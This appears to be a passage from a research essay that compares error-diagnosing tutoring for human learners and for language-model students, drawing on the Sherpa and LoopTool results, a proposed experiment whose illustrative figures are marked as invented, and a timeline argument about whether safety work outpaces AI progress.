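A more philosophical defence is that what we call a misconception in a model may not be a false belief. A child who adds denominators usually thinks this is how to add fractions, and a good counter-example can change the child's mind. The models that looked only one digit ahead when adding had a limited procedure but perhaps no false belief about addition, and explaining carrying might not have removed the limit. Many other model errors change from one attempt to the next, so there is no stable rule for an explanation to correct.

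For teaching, however, it may be enough that an error is predictable and the right lesson removes it. When Forge's agent took the first page of search results for the complete list, the teacher responded with an instruction to check every page. Whether the agent "believed" anything about search results hardly affects how the lesson should be designed. The distinction between models and people would matter if they needed different kinds of correction, and the evidence on small edits to a student's own attempt suggests that they sometimes do. Deshmukh and colleagues' student learned better from minimal corrections than from large rewrites because of how training changes its weights, which has no obvious equivalent in a classroom.

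### Small gains and repeated lessons

A gain of one point refutes the claim that models gain nothing from misconception-aware teaching, and it may be worthwhile if it costs very little. A developer can repeat a diagnosis far more cheaply than a school can repeat a lesson, and can use the result in every copy of a model.

However, the gains can shrink as training is repeated. LoopTool's score rose by 1.8 points in its second round of training, 1.3 in the third and 0.6 in the fourth. These figures cover the whole method, including the correction of faulty labels, and Zhang and colleagues stopped after four rounds. Still, they suggest that multiplying a one-point gain by the number of planned rounds could overestimate the total improvement.

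The size of the student may matter as well. When Zhang and colleagues tried LoopTool on models of different sizes, the second round added 0.7 points for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.8 for the largest (8 billion). They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, since a larger model is more likely to find a correct answer that training can then reward. Two rounds on models of up to 8 billion parameters can't establish whether the pattern continues in larger models, but if it does, measurements on small students will understate what error-based training can do for the systems that worry safety researchers.

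### Whether tutoring can improve on its own

Even if people gain more from a better tutor, developers may be unable to build one without improving the model in other ways. Chandar raises this doubt about AI meant to assist workers without replacing them. New models outperform old ones on almost every test, which suggests that the skills improve together. The LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* makes a similar argument about skills that would help with AI safety research, such as philosophical reasoning. One of its examples is the instruction "let's think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers but helped lead to today's reasoning models. Its author would reconsider if someone improved a narrow skill in a language model by a method that had no wider use.

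Sherpa meets half of this condition. Its training raised the score for tutoring replies from 52.5% to 79.2%, while the teacher's score for solving mathematics problems rose only from 92.1% to 93.2%. The problem-solving score had little room to rise, but the result still suggests that a model can become a better tutor without becoming much better at the subject. The method clearly has a use beyond teaching people, because Sherpa rewards a teacher when a student model solves more problems and so already trains one model to help another.

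LoopTool is a less reassuring comparison, because its student also scored higher in other subjects after training on tool calls. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 70% and from 57% to 67% on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, and from 42% to 46% on a programming test. Each year's competition has only 30 questions across two papers, so ten points is three more correct answers, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from diagnosing errors. Still, the effects of practice aimed at one narrow kind of failure were not clearly limited to tool calls.

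General progress in language models can also produce good tutors. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no extra training, matched Sherpa's best teacher and was far better at locating mistakes. If skill at diagnosis comes with general ability, a funder who wants better diagnosis for pupils may get it mainly from the same progress that makes agents more capable.

### Evidence of transfer in each direction

Sherpa is the best evidence that teaching skill can transfer from machine students to people. Its teacher model practised only on student models, but training improved its score on a benchmark designed for tutoring people. Of 96 high-school teachers, 87 chose the trained model's replies more often than the original's. If practice on models improves tutors for people, the two kinds of teaching must have something in common.

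This evidence is limited because Xu and colleagues did not test human pupils. Their teacher also became worse at locating mistakes after training, so the skill that transferred was probably giving clear, well-structured guidance rather than diagnosing mistakes.

Another of their experiments shows that a change to the teacher can affect the two audiences differently. They trained a version of the teacher with a small penalty for messages that the simulated students' gates blocked. Student models learned about as much from this version as from the original, but it scored 70.6% for its tutoring replies, compared with the original's 79.2%. A developer who looked only at the student models' results would have missed the loss. An improvement for people could be missed in the same way, which offers some support for the idea that the benefits to people and to machines can be separated.

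There is indirect evidence that ideas about teaching people can also help teach models. Sherpa's gates used ideas from education research, and training with them produced a better teacher for student models. But people supplied those ideas in advance, so this doesn't show that a tutor that improves by working with human pupils also gets better at teaching models.

Researchers could easily run that experiment by taking a language model before and after training on human tutoring and having both versions teach the same student model. Xu and colleagues mention several possibly suitable tutoring systems trained on demonstrations of teaching, including Google's LearnLM. If the student model learned much more from the trained version, that would count against the idea that tutoring skill mainly serves people. If it learned no more, that would suggest that practice with people teaches something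 machines can't use.

### Testing one improvement on people and models

To find out whether misconception-aware teaching helps people much more than models, researchers need to test the same change in teaching on both. The imaginary "wug" machine from Ross and Andreas's human experiment would suit this test, because neither people nor models have seen it before. Every learner could start with the same misleading note from Dr. Smith. Half of the people and half of the student models would then get lessons based on their own answers. The rest would get the same number of lessons, written for another learner with a different misconception. All the learners would then predict the machine's output for new numbers.

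The following results are invented to show how the comparison would work:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from lessons written for another learner, in points | 10 | 30 |
| Gain from lessons based on the learner's own errors, in points | 15 | 33 |
| Added by diagnosis, in points | 5 | 3 |
| Share of the gain due to diagnosis | 33% | 9% |

In this example, the models learn more overall, but diagnosis helps people more, which would support the claim that people benefit more from it. Similar figures in both columns would count against that claim. Researchers should also repeat the test with a natural misconception. People may give up a stranger's hint more easily than a rule they have used for years, and language models often abandon an error too readily when they have been told to imitate it.

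Most of the expense would come from the human half of the experiment. Scores in the study of 400 adults varied so widely that each group would need about 600 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points at the usual significance level. The published study had about 100 per group. The model half would need fewer learners because researchers can start from identical copies, but it should include several different models. The experiment should also record the cost of each lesson, since ten rounds of teaching a model might cost less than one session with a person.

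A result in favour of people still wouldn't prove that better teaching makes the world safer. The LessWrong post points out that some protective work, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development, needs time more than skill. Suppose a safety programme and a dangerous AI system are both ten years away. The programme needs six years of research, which better teaching shortens by 10%, and four years of negotiations that can't go any faster, so it now takes 9.4 years. If the same advance in teaching shortens AI development by only 7%, the dangerous system arrives after 9.3 years, just before the programme is ready. A funder would therefore also need to know how much diagnosis speeds up AI development as a whole, which tutoring and tool-use tests can't measure.
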